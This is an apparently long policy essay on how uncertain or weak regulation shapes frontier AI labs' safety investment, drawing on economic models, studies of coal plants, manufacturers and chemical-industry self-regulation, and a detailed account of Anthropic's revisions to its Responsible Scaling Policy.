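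Suppose a safety law would be worth 50 to campaigners and would cost a lab 60, and campaigners would have to spend 20 to get it passed. If the lab does nothing, they lobby and gain 30 after lobbying costs. If the lab voluntarily provides safeguards worth 30 to them, the law would add only 20, which is what lobbying costs, so they have no reason to lobby. If these safeguards cost the lab as much per unit of benefit as the law would, the lab spends 36 instead of 60, and the campaigners still gain 30.

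The lab offers more safeguards when the threat of a law is greater. If a hostile Congress doubled the cost of lobbying to 40, safeguards worth 10 to the campaigners would be enough to persuade them not to lobby. At a cost of 50 or more, the lab would offer nothing. The model therefore predicts that labs will make promises when a law looks likely and lose interest when it does not. Promises that a lab can withdraw may also be less effective, because campaigners have less reason to hold off if they expect the lab to drop its safeguards once a law looks unlikely.

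This model is about how likely and how strict regulation is. In its simple form, everyone knows what lobbying costs and what it would achieve. If the lab did not know how determined the campaigners were, it might offer more than it needed to, as insurance, or gamble on offering less. The model's central prediction is the same either way. The White House described the 2023 voluntary commitments as a bridge to government action. A lab that had signed them mainly to influence that action would have had less reason to keep them once a federal law became less likely.

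### Voluntary commitments in a race

Labs also watch one another. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han et al., 2022) models teams racing to be the first to dominate an area of AI. A team can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster. Over time, teams copy whichever approach has been more successful.

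Suppose two labs are racing for a prize worth 100, which they share equally if they move at the same speed. Precautions cost 10, so if both labs take them, each ends up with 40. A lab that skips precautions while its rival takes them wins the whole prize, but has a 30% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains, so it expects 70. The careful lab loses the 10 it spent. If both skip precautions, each expects 35. Each lab does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, but both end up with less than if they had been careful.

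Han and colleagues warn governments against punishing all corner-cutting when the risk is low. If the chance of disaster in the example were only 10%, two labs that cut corners would each expect a payoff of 45, but only 40 if a government forced them to take precautions. These payoffs leave out harm to everyone else, so they greatly overstate the case against regulation when the risks are catastrophic.

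Their alternative is a voluntary agreement to act safely that penalizes only teams that join and then break it. In the two-lab example, suppose a pledge takes effect only if both labs sign it, and the penalty for breaking it is 50. When the risk is 30%, both labs sign because each expects 40 with the pledge and 35 without it. A lab that signed and then broke the pledge would expect 20. When the risk is 10%, both labs prefer not to sign.

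Only the sanction keeps labs to the pledge here. If labs expected to face it only half the time, breaking the pledge would yield 45, and the agreement would collapse. A fine of 25 that labs were certain to pay would have the same result, because the pledge fails when the expected penalty is too small, even if enforcement is predictable. Baker and Raskolnikov reached a similar conclusion about firms that care only about average outcomes. These firms don't care how unpredictable detection and sanctions are, as long as the averages stay the same.

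### How a weak standard can lower safety

A rule can reduce safety even when everyone knows exactly what it requires. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two are business partners, so the results don't apply directly to a race between labs.

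The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree on how to divide their revenue. Next, the developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last. Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

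In the paper's simplest example, a product with a safety level of 0.5 brings in revenue of 0.5, and a company that adds 0.25 of safety pays 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. Without regulation, and with revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, which is below the product's existing safety level, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. If they still split the revenue equally, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. The product's safety falls to 0.49. In the paper's own version, the two companies can renegotiate their shares, and safety falls to the same level.

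The drop can be larger. If the companies split the revenue equally and the regulator sets the minimum at 0.38, the same arithmetic gives a safety level of 0.38. The developer earns more by ignoring a minimum below 0.375 and continuing as before, while a minimum above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in any game of this basic form in which both companies get some of the revenue, there is a minimum for the specialist that makes the product less safe than having no rule.

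Rules for both companies can instead raise safety. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without regulation. A promise between them would not achieve this, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the agreed 0.5. The developer would then earn only 0.125, and since it can foresee this, it never makes the larger investment. A binding rule makes the specialist's promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

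The paper examines how strict a rule is and whom it covers, and it assumes that the rule never changes. The following extension, which is not in the paper, uses its numbers to show what the risk of repeal might do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government will repeal the specialist's requirement after the developer has invested. The developer then expects to earn the average of 0.25 and 0.125, which is 0.1875, exactly what it earned with no regulation. If repeal were any more likely, the developer would prefer no rules. In this extension, an unreliable rule loses much of its value as a way to make a partner keep its commitments.

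The backfiring result is a poor guide to the laws that now apply to frontier labs. It arises when the regulator regulates the company that adapts the model but not the developer. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly regulate the developer.

### What labs would spend without regulation

A lab has some reason to pay for safety even if no government asks it to. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines one such reason, which is that business customers will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will either train the model further itself or pay the developer to do so.

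In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to several competing firms. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add safety training before competing for consumers. A firm's target level of safety is higher when accidents cost more and lower when training data are expensive. The firm spends only enough to close the gap between that target and the safety the developer has provided. If the developer spends more, the firms spend less, but the total level of safety never falls.

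The competing firms usually invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because safety lowers a firm's costs, which helps it take sales from its rivals. The developer, however, may invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of work that benefits every customer and recovers only part of the gain through its fees. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it gets half the gain. It gets less if it charges by usage, since usage fees also discourage customers from using the model.

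Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy finds that a minimum standard never lowers safety, whether it applies to the developer or to its customers, though a standard that is too strict can still drive the developer out of the market or lead firms to reject the model. He attributes the different finding partly to the earlier model's simplified costs and lack of competing customers. The order of events probably also matters. In the earlier model, the developer secures its share of the revenue before deciding how much to spend, so it can leave the work to the specialist without reducing that share. In Tsoy's model, the companies bargain after the developer has spent, and a developer that has left more work to its customers has to accept a lower fee. The danger from weak standards therefore seems to depend a good deal on how companies write their contracts.

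Tsoy's model has no uncertainty about policy, and he explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which seriously limits how well it applies here. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives accurate advice, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, since almost all the harm from an attack would fall on other people. Market incentives are probably weakest for the risks that safety frameworks address.

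### Which assumptions fit frontier labs?

| Model | What it concerns | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to invest (Bernanke; Dixit and Pindyck; Stokey) | Uncertainty | Firms delay spending they cannot recover if they expect to learn more soon and delay is cheap |
| Vague legal standards (Calfee and Craswell) | Uncertainty | Firms take extra care if narrowly failing is costly, and too little if penalties are small |
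| Forestalling a law (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett) | How likely and how strict a law is | Firms promise more when the threat of a law grows, and less when it fades |
| Commitments in a race (Han and colleagues) | Competition and penalties | Voluntary pledges can work if breaking them is costly enough |
| Weak standards (Laufer and colleagues) | Stringency and whom the rule binds | A weak rule for specialists alone can lower safety, while suitable rules for both companies help both |
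| Market incentives (Tsoy) | Customer demand and stringency | Developers pay for some safety without a law, but possibly too little |

The theory of waiting applies only to spending that a lab cannot recover, and much safety spending is recoverable. If a lab stops testing for one risk, it can move the researchers and computing power to other work. A secure building or a reporting system built for a single regulator would be harder to reuse, so a lab is most likely to delay spending on those. The theory also requires the possible rules to differ enough for a wrong guess to be expensive. Since the schemes that CSIS compared have so much in common, a lab is unlikely to regret spending on a safety framework or risk assessment, whichever scheme prevails.

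Vague standards make a lab more careful only if the penalty is large and extra care makes it less likely. The June 2026 order showed that the government can impose heavy costs on a lab at short notice, but it is much less clear that more testing would have prevented the order. In the earlier example, a firm would take no care if it faced a 30% chance of a penalty of 20 whatever it did. If the order was as unexplained as Krikorian complained, other labs cannot tell what Anthropic should have done differently, so they have little reason to respond with more safety work. State laws on safety frameworks fit the theory better. A lab that is unsure what California means by a "material modification" can reduce its legal risk by justifying more of its changes than the law may require.

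Frontier labs seem to be in the kind of race that Han and colleagues describe, but their voluntary commitments lack the sanction that makes pledges hold in the model. A lab that breaks a commitment may lose some trust, and the lab itself usually decides whether it has broken one. The two supply-chain models describe a lab's dealings with its business customers reasonably well, but they leave out rival labs that could win those customers with a cheaper or more capable AI model.

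In their basic form, these models also assume that firms care only about their own profits. Some people who run labs presumably value safety for its own sake, and their labs would put a higher value on safeguards that no law requires. In the waiting example, a lab that valued the safeguard at 105 even without a rule would invest at once, however likely it thought a rule was, because the safeguard would be worth more to it than it costs.

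## What do studies of other firms and industries show?

Economists have tested the theory of waiting on power plants and manufacturers, and management researchers have followed chemical companies that promised to regulate themselves. None of the studies below covers a frontier lab. Only one is an experiment that makes a policy less predictable without changing its average strictness.

### Managers who read about AI regulation

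The study closest to AI is a survey of companies that use it. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) gave American managers a short text about regulation and then asked about their plans for AI. According to the team's working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), they ran the survey online in August 2019 and kept 1,245 of 2,610 responses. All came from managers at firms with at least 50 employees in health care, retail or transport.

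About a fifth of the managers read a paragraph that mentioned safety, bias and transparency but no law. The rest each read about one of four kinds of regulation: a proposed federal law on disclosing and assessing AI systems, the regulator for the manager's own industry, existing law such as liability for negligence, or California's privacy law.

All four texts led managers to rate safety and accidents as more important. Managers who read them also planned to use less AI, though for the text on industry regulators the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Managers who read about the federal bill planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes, down from an average of 3.4. They also gave three percentage points more of an imaginary AI budget to developing a strategy, and took most of that from training staff and buying AI products.

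This suggests that thinking about regulation can make managers more concerned about safety. But no group read that a law might be reversed, so the experiment didn't test the effect of unpredictable regulation. The budget had no category for safety, so the added concern might not have led to any spending. The team's own Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, also stresses that the study measured intentions, not behaviour.

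One result is weak evidence that uncertainty plays a role. Reminding managers of existing law reduced their planned use of AI at least as much as telling them about the new bill. Lee and colleagues think this is because managers don't know how existing laws apply to AI. But a reminder that someone might sue could discourage managers from using AI even if the law were clear.

### Coal plants that waited for a court

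In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that, from 2010, coal plants in the eastern states would need two permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule should not cover them, and the court did not settle the matter until December 2008. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared plants in those three states with plants elsewhere that were much more likely to have to comply.

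A power plant can cut its sulphur emissions by installing a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas but is expensive to install, or by burning coal that contains less sulphur, which can be reversed at any time. Among generating units without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than others under the rule to have one by 2009. Their operators seem to have bought lower-sulphur coal instead, though the estimates for coal are imprecise.

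After the court ruled that Texas and Florida had to comply, plants there became more likely than others to install scrubbers in 2010, about as soon as they could have built them. The court released Minnesota from the rule, and none of its nine units without scrubbers added one in the next two years. Both results are close to what the theory of waiting predicts. The published version of the study, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), estimates that plants in the three states cut pollution by 13% less on average and that the delay added $124 million to compliance costs.

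The three states were not a random sample. Their plants were newer and already cleaner, so they had less pollution left to cut. When Dorsey matched these plants with similar ones elsewhere, the gap was smaller but still clear. He found no such gap in how the same states had responded to an earlier pollution programme.

A harder problem is that the lawsuit made the rule both less predictable and less likely to apply. A plant that confidently expected a weaker rule would also have put off buying a scrubber. Dorsey says that policy uncertainty in practice is usually a change in the chance that a fixed rule will take effect. His study therefore measures the combined effect of expecting a weaker rule and being less certain about it. The effect was large. While the case lasted, plants in the three states did not cut their emission rates detectably more than plants in states that the rule never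 covered.

The effect was also about three times as large at plants that sold electricity at market prices as at plants where regulators set prices and could let owners recover the cost of a scrubber from customers. Frontier labs are more like the first group, since no regulator guarantees them a return on a safeguard.

A government's past behaviour may affect how firms respond to its rules even when no case is pending. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied American states that required electricity suppliers to use some renewable energy. According to Dorsey's summary, these requirements raised investment in renewable generation on average, but by significantly less in states that had reversed regulations before. If labs reason the same way, the revocation of the Biden order could weaken their response to the next federal rule, even one with very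 different content. The evidence is indirect, though, because states that reverse their policies may also deter investors for other reasons.

### Separating uncertainty from strictness

Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Firms Invest Green?*, avoided the problem in Dorsey's study by setting both the strictness and the uncertainty themselves. In February 2026 they asked 830 German manufacturers to consider five imaginary projects that would reduce the firm's carbon emissions. Each project came with an expected carbon price, from €50 to €200 a tonne, and a range of possible prices. A higher carbon price makes the project more worthwhile because pollution becomes more expensive. The researchers assigned the expected price and the range randomly and independently, so they could widen the range without changing the average price.

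Firms then said how likely they would be to invest, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from −5 to +5.

| Range around the expected carbon price | Average willingness to invest |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | +1.00 |
| ±25% | +0.65 |
| ±50% | +0.51 |
| ±75% | +0.07 |
| ±100% | −0.32 |

In the main statistical model, firms' willingness to invest fell by 1.27 points when price uncertainty went from none to the widest range, and rose by 1.38 points when the price went from €50 to €200. Firms were about as willing to invest at a known price of €50 as at an expected price of €175 that could be anywhere from zero to €350.

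This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that unpredictability can discourage investment by itself. But the projects were hypothetical, and only 36% of the firms invited gave usable answers. Firms were not told that they would learn more by waiting, so the result may partly reflect a simple dislike of risk. Waiting for information and disliking risk would have the same immediate effect on a lab's decision about whether to spend money on a safeguard. The later effects would differ, because a lab that is waiting will act once the rules are clear.

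Dolls and colleagues also asked firms what they thought of climate policy. Firms that found it credible had an average willingness to invest of 1.44, compared with 0.09 for firms that did not. Firms that saw a high risk of reversal responded about half as strongly to the carbon price as firms that saw a low risk. The researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, so a manager's general enthusiasm for climate policy might explain both the belief and the willingness to invest. Still, the pattern fits Fabrizio's finding and suggests that making a rule stricter achieves less if firms expect the next government to scrap it.

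Data on actual spending point in the same direction. In a talk at the Frankfurt School (2026), researchers reported that the green share of German firms' capital spending fell from 16% to about 10% after a court ruling that, in their view, damaged the credibility of the government's commitments. Total investment held up, so firms do not seem to have run short of money. However, they may have been responding to an expected drop in public support for green projects, and not only to doubts about its reliability.

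*Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment* (Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, 2023) studies uncertainty with a clearer cause. Chinese cities receive environmental subsidies that depend partly on air pollution, which depends on the weather. Where the weather made subsidies harder to predict, firms spent less on green research, employed fewer people to do it and applied for fewer patents. Uncertainty can therefore affect research as well as buildings and equipment. A firm can move researchers to other work, but it may hesitate to hire and train them if it cannot tell whether the money will continue.

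*Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) finds that firms short of finance are less likely than others to invest in pollution control, and that the gap grows when future environmental rules are uncertain, for example because of a close election for state governor. If the same holds in AI, unpredictable rules would harm safety work more at a lab short of money than at a well-funded one.

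### Firms that invested anyway

Some firms invest even when they cannot predict how regulation will develop. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) examines companies that produced 80% of Germany's electricity and could not predict how the EU's carbon market would develop. Companies still invested, for three reasons: to secure resources that would help them compete, to make better use of resources they already had, and to relieve pressure from the institutions around them.

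Labs could have similar reasons. A lab might hire scarce safety researchers before a rival does, extend testing tools that it already uses to improve its products, or publish a safety framework because customers and officials expect one. A case study like this can show why some firms invest despite uncertainty, but not whether uncertainty increases or reduces investment overall.

Brooke Wang found that American firms adopted more technology to reduce pollution when climate policy was uncertain. Their emissions fell, but not because they produced less. The appendix to Wang's *Waiting or Acting* explains how to measure this uncertainty by counting articles in eight newspapers that mention uncertainty together with climate and policy.

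Wang's firms and Dorsey's plants were in different situations, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. When policy was uncertain, Wang's polluting firms were also more likely to face EPA penalties, and large investors cut their holdings in them. They therefore had an immediate reason to reduce pollution, whatever Congress did next. Dorsey's plants were waiting for one court decision that would determine whether they needed a scrubber at all. Together, the studies suggest that uncertainty is less harmful when an agency is already enforcing some law. This also fits the theory that a vague standard makes firms careful only if they expect to be penalized for falling short.

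### Innovation and safety can move apart

The wider literature is mostly about innovation. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) reviewed it in April for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*. They found no consistent evidence that regulation itself helps or harms innovation. For example, the EU's data protection law reduced some firms' revenue and venture funding but increased demand for privacy technology. The evidence on uncertainty was more consistent, and most of it showed firms, especially smaller ones, delaying or reducing investment.

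One study in their review found that a company with the first medical device of a new type spends about a third longer in the American approval process than the companies that follow it. The delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. This may be relevant to frontier labs, which often bring officials a kind of model that nobody has assessed before.

The review is not evidence about safety, because a lab that delays a release may also be exposing the public to less risk. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with pollution. When climate policy becomes less certain, firms exposed to climate change cut investment and research more than other firms do, and both output and emissions fall across the economy.

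Uncertainty can cost firms money while benefiting the public. In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2025) studied another EPA rule, on mercury and other toxic emissions. They inferred from power companies' behaviour that the companies' estimate of the chance of enforcement fell as low as 43%. Resolving the uncertainty early would have raised the companies' profits by $1.39 billion, but would also have raised the cost of pollution by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion. One possible reason is that some companies close plants when they fear a costly rule, and a closed plant stops polluting even if the rule never takes effect.

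### When do firms keep voluntary promises?

The chemical industry offers a close parallel to the labs' voluntary commitments. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. All of the association's members, about 180 firms in the late 1990s, had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

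In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe an industry association's programme that had very little enforcement. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's codes listed procedures that firms should have, but they did not say how much pollution a firm should cut. Each firm assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

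King and Lenox asked whether such a programme could work through peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good practice, or whether firms would join for the sake of their reputation and then do little. After comparing members with non-members, they concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. They also pointed out that a shared standard can hide careless firms, because outsiders cannot tell them from careful ones until they can measure what each firm does.

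Much of this applies to safety frameworks, which labs also enforce on themselves, although an if-then commitment is more specific than most of the chemical codes. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds that the whole industry is often harmed when one member fails to regulate itself. A serious accident at one lab could bring regulation on all of them, so they share an interest in safety, but each lab also has a reason to leave the expense to others.

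An industry representative told The Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the association had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. Lenox told the newspaper that the chemical industry as a whole had become cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. An industry with a weak voluntary programme can therefore improve for other reasons, so a lab's good record is not enough to show that its safety framework was the cause.

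King's later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. The more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The American nuclear industry had a similar arrangement. According to King and Lenox, its self-regulatory body twice gave its assessments of members to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

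Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked at surveillance and threats separately in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor record of compliance.

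This is hard to reconcile with King's view that the threat of regulation makes programmes effective. Perhaps the threat leads firms to make promises, but inspection does more to make them keep those promises. If so, the promises that labs make to head off a law would need the closest monitoring. A government could also weaken voluntary commitments, without repealing any penalty, by changing its inspectors' focus every year or two. Neither study tests this last point, because neither varies how predictable the government is.

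### How far do other industries resemble AI?

A scrubber takes one or two years to build, so plants in Texas and Florida could wait more than three years for the court's decision and then catch up, although their pollution still did harm while they waited. If a lab released a model without a safeguard during such a delay, and the model helped somebody carry out a biological attack, adding the safeguard later would not undo the harm. Even a short pause in safety spending could therefore matter more in AI than in most of the industries that economists have studied.

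On the other hand, labs probably have less reason to pause, because they can reuse much of their investment in safety. They may respond to uncertain rules as the coal plants seem to have done, by choosing measures they can easily reverse. A lab might restrict access to a model, for example, instead of building a secure facility to one agency's specifications. Counting only the facilities would then overestimate the fall in safety effort. The replacement measures might also be weaker, since a lab can lift a restriction as quickly as it imposed it.

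Power companies also knew they could satisfy the regulator by buying a scrubber, cleaner coal or more permits, each of which had a price. AI labs cannot buy anything that reliably prevents a model from behaving dangerously. A lab may therefore hesitate over a safeguard because it doubts the safeguard works, whatever it expects from the government. Studies of mature technology cannot show how this doubt combines with uncertainty about regulation.

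The effects on AI labs would also be harder to measure. Dorsey had continuous emissions data for more than 1,100 coal units and could study a lawsuit that affected only three states. There are perhaps a dozen frontier labs, and their safety spending is largely unpublished. A change in federal policy usually affects all the American labs at once, which leaves no comparison group.

The research on voluntary programmes seems to apply best to AI labs. Self-assessment and effort that outsiders could not see undermined Responsible Care, and both are at least as common among AI labs. But that research mainly supports inspection and penalties, and a predictable government that provided neither would not solve the problem. The findings on policy credibility are also plausible for labs, because any company has reason to discount a rule it expects to disappear. The research on waiting is a weaker guide.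 It gives some reason to expect delays in expensive work that a lab would do for only one regulator, but no basis for estimating whether total safety spending would fall, or by how much. A study of what AI companies did with their compliance teams when the EU postponed some of its AI rules would be more informative than another study of power plants.

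## Did labs weaken their pause commitments because of government policy?

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a frontier lab weakening a safety promise. On 24 February 2026, it replaced version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3, which dropped its pause commitment, and named the political climate as one of its reasons. By then, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had published frameworks that made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. These changes have dates, wording and stated reasons, so we can check whether government policy was a likely cause. If it was, the labs may have been reacting to rules they could not predict or to rules they expected to stay weak.

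### What version 2 required

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy paired thresholds of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. Its last edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. That model needed the ASL-3 standard, which combined defences against misuse with security against most thieves, though not against states that targeted Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security. If it could not show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

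If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as answering questions on a risky subject with a weaker model. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model from users, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps. The training pause depended only on security, so the company could keep training while its defences against misuse were unfinished.

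The policy was vaguer about more dangerous models. Anthropic left the ASL-4 standard largely undefined, except that its security measures would protect the weights against theft by states. One trigger for ASL-4 security was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 computing power grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training added a factor of 3. These multiply to about 35 times a year. The trigger would be met if Anthropic saw or projected two years of such progress in one year, which would be roughly a thousandfold increase (35 squared).

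Version 2 also had an escape clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

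Williams and Freund trace the clause back to 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened it in version 2.0, in October 2024, which in principle made all the safeguards conditional. Many readers still thought the pause commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

### What version 3 dropped, kept and added

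In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic removed what version 2.2 had called "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models, and it no longer unilaterally promises to protect its weights against theft by states. Under version 2, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic also had to write a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3 has no such threshold. Anthropic also removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the policy, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this.

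Anthropic did not lower any safeguard in force. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it has followed its procedures.

The main structural change is that Anthropic now publishes two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Security against state-backed theft is now only a recommendation to the industry.

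Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as binding. Its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its public models and from any internal models that add significant risk.

The rules for these reports keep the reasoning behind the old escape clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) still lets the company cite the danger that rivals' models pose anyway as part of its reason for going ahead with a risky model, but requires it to explain the comparison in the report. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must approve the report.

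Version 3 also reversed Anthropic's competitor-contingent clause, which ties its safeguards to what rivals do. Version 2 started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if a rival was careless, while version 3 starts from modest ones that it will strengthen in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes two situations in which the company would delay a highly capable model until it could make a stronger case for safety. One is that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk of catastrophe.

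Neither condition covers probably the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

The four revisions between April and July 2026 strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it has redacted a report, but it also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Suppose AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would be without them, while a chip shortage halves it. That could have reached the threshold under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4, which also requires progress to be twice as fast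 as any sustained pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI.

Anthropic has acted on the new commitments. It published a *Risk Report* in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed one goal almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method that works at least as well as paying outsiders to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. A nonbinding goal can therefore still lead to safety work, at least when the work does not require the company to hold back a product.

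### The reasons Anthropic gave

Of the three causes that Anthropic named, only the political climate directly concerns regulation. Another, the ambiguity of its test results, would have been just as much of a problem under a perfectly predictable government. The company had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it could clearly show governments and other labs that a danger had arrived. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such studies finish.

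On politics, Anthropic wrote that government action on safety had been slow, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level. This is a complaint about how little the government was doing. Anthropic did not write that it was unable to tell what the rules would be. It even counted the California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice among the old policy's successes, since they require labs to publish frameworks like its own. (It meets those legal duties mainly through a separate compliance framework.)

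Anthropic also argued that some future safeguards may be beyond any single company. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which considered it "currently not possible" to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers and thought that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. That level of security is one above the minimum named in version 2, although Anthropic had warned that it might need more than the minimum. A lab in this position needs the government's help with security more than it needs regulation.

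The policy has a different emphasis from the announcement. In the introduction to version 3.1, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem in which the least careful labs would set the pace if one lab paused while others went ahead. The introduction does not list the political climate as a cause. It also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of competition that it expected.

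Williams and Freund report an argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. Declaring it would have committed the company to very costly safeguards or a pause. The public might therefore have got a misleading picture of the risk. On this account, a strict promise that a lab enforces on itself can make the lab less honest.

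Events in November 2026 partly support this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. Under version 2, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to choose between providing security against state-backed theft, using the escape clause and halting. Under version 3, the main consequences are research projects, closer monitoring of its own development work and possibly outside review.

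Anthropic made this declaration while the evidence was still a forecast, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus for a stock market listing, and the risk of being sued for leaving out an important fact was itself a strong reason to be frank.

Karnofsky's argument is also awkward for Anthropic. Critics have argued that if the company cannot trust itself to measure the capabilities that would make it pause, there is reason to doubt voluntary self-governance in general. If an outside body decided when a model had crossed a threshold, that would remove the company's incentive to find that it hadn't. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes that third-party governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice, which suggests that the problem is the lack of any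 rule at all.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many critics think so. PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's original statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's candour in announcing the change beforehand. But he argued that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future. In a second post, he concluded that version 3 is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

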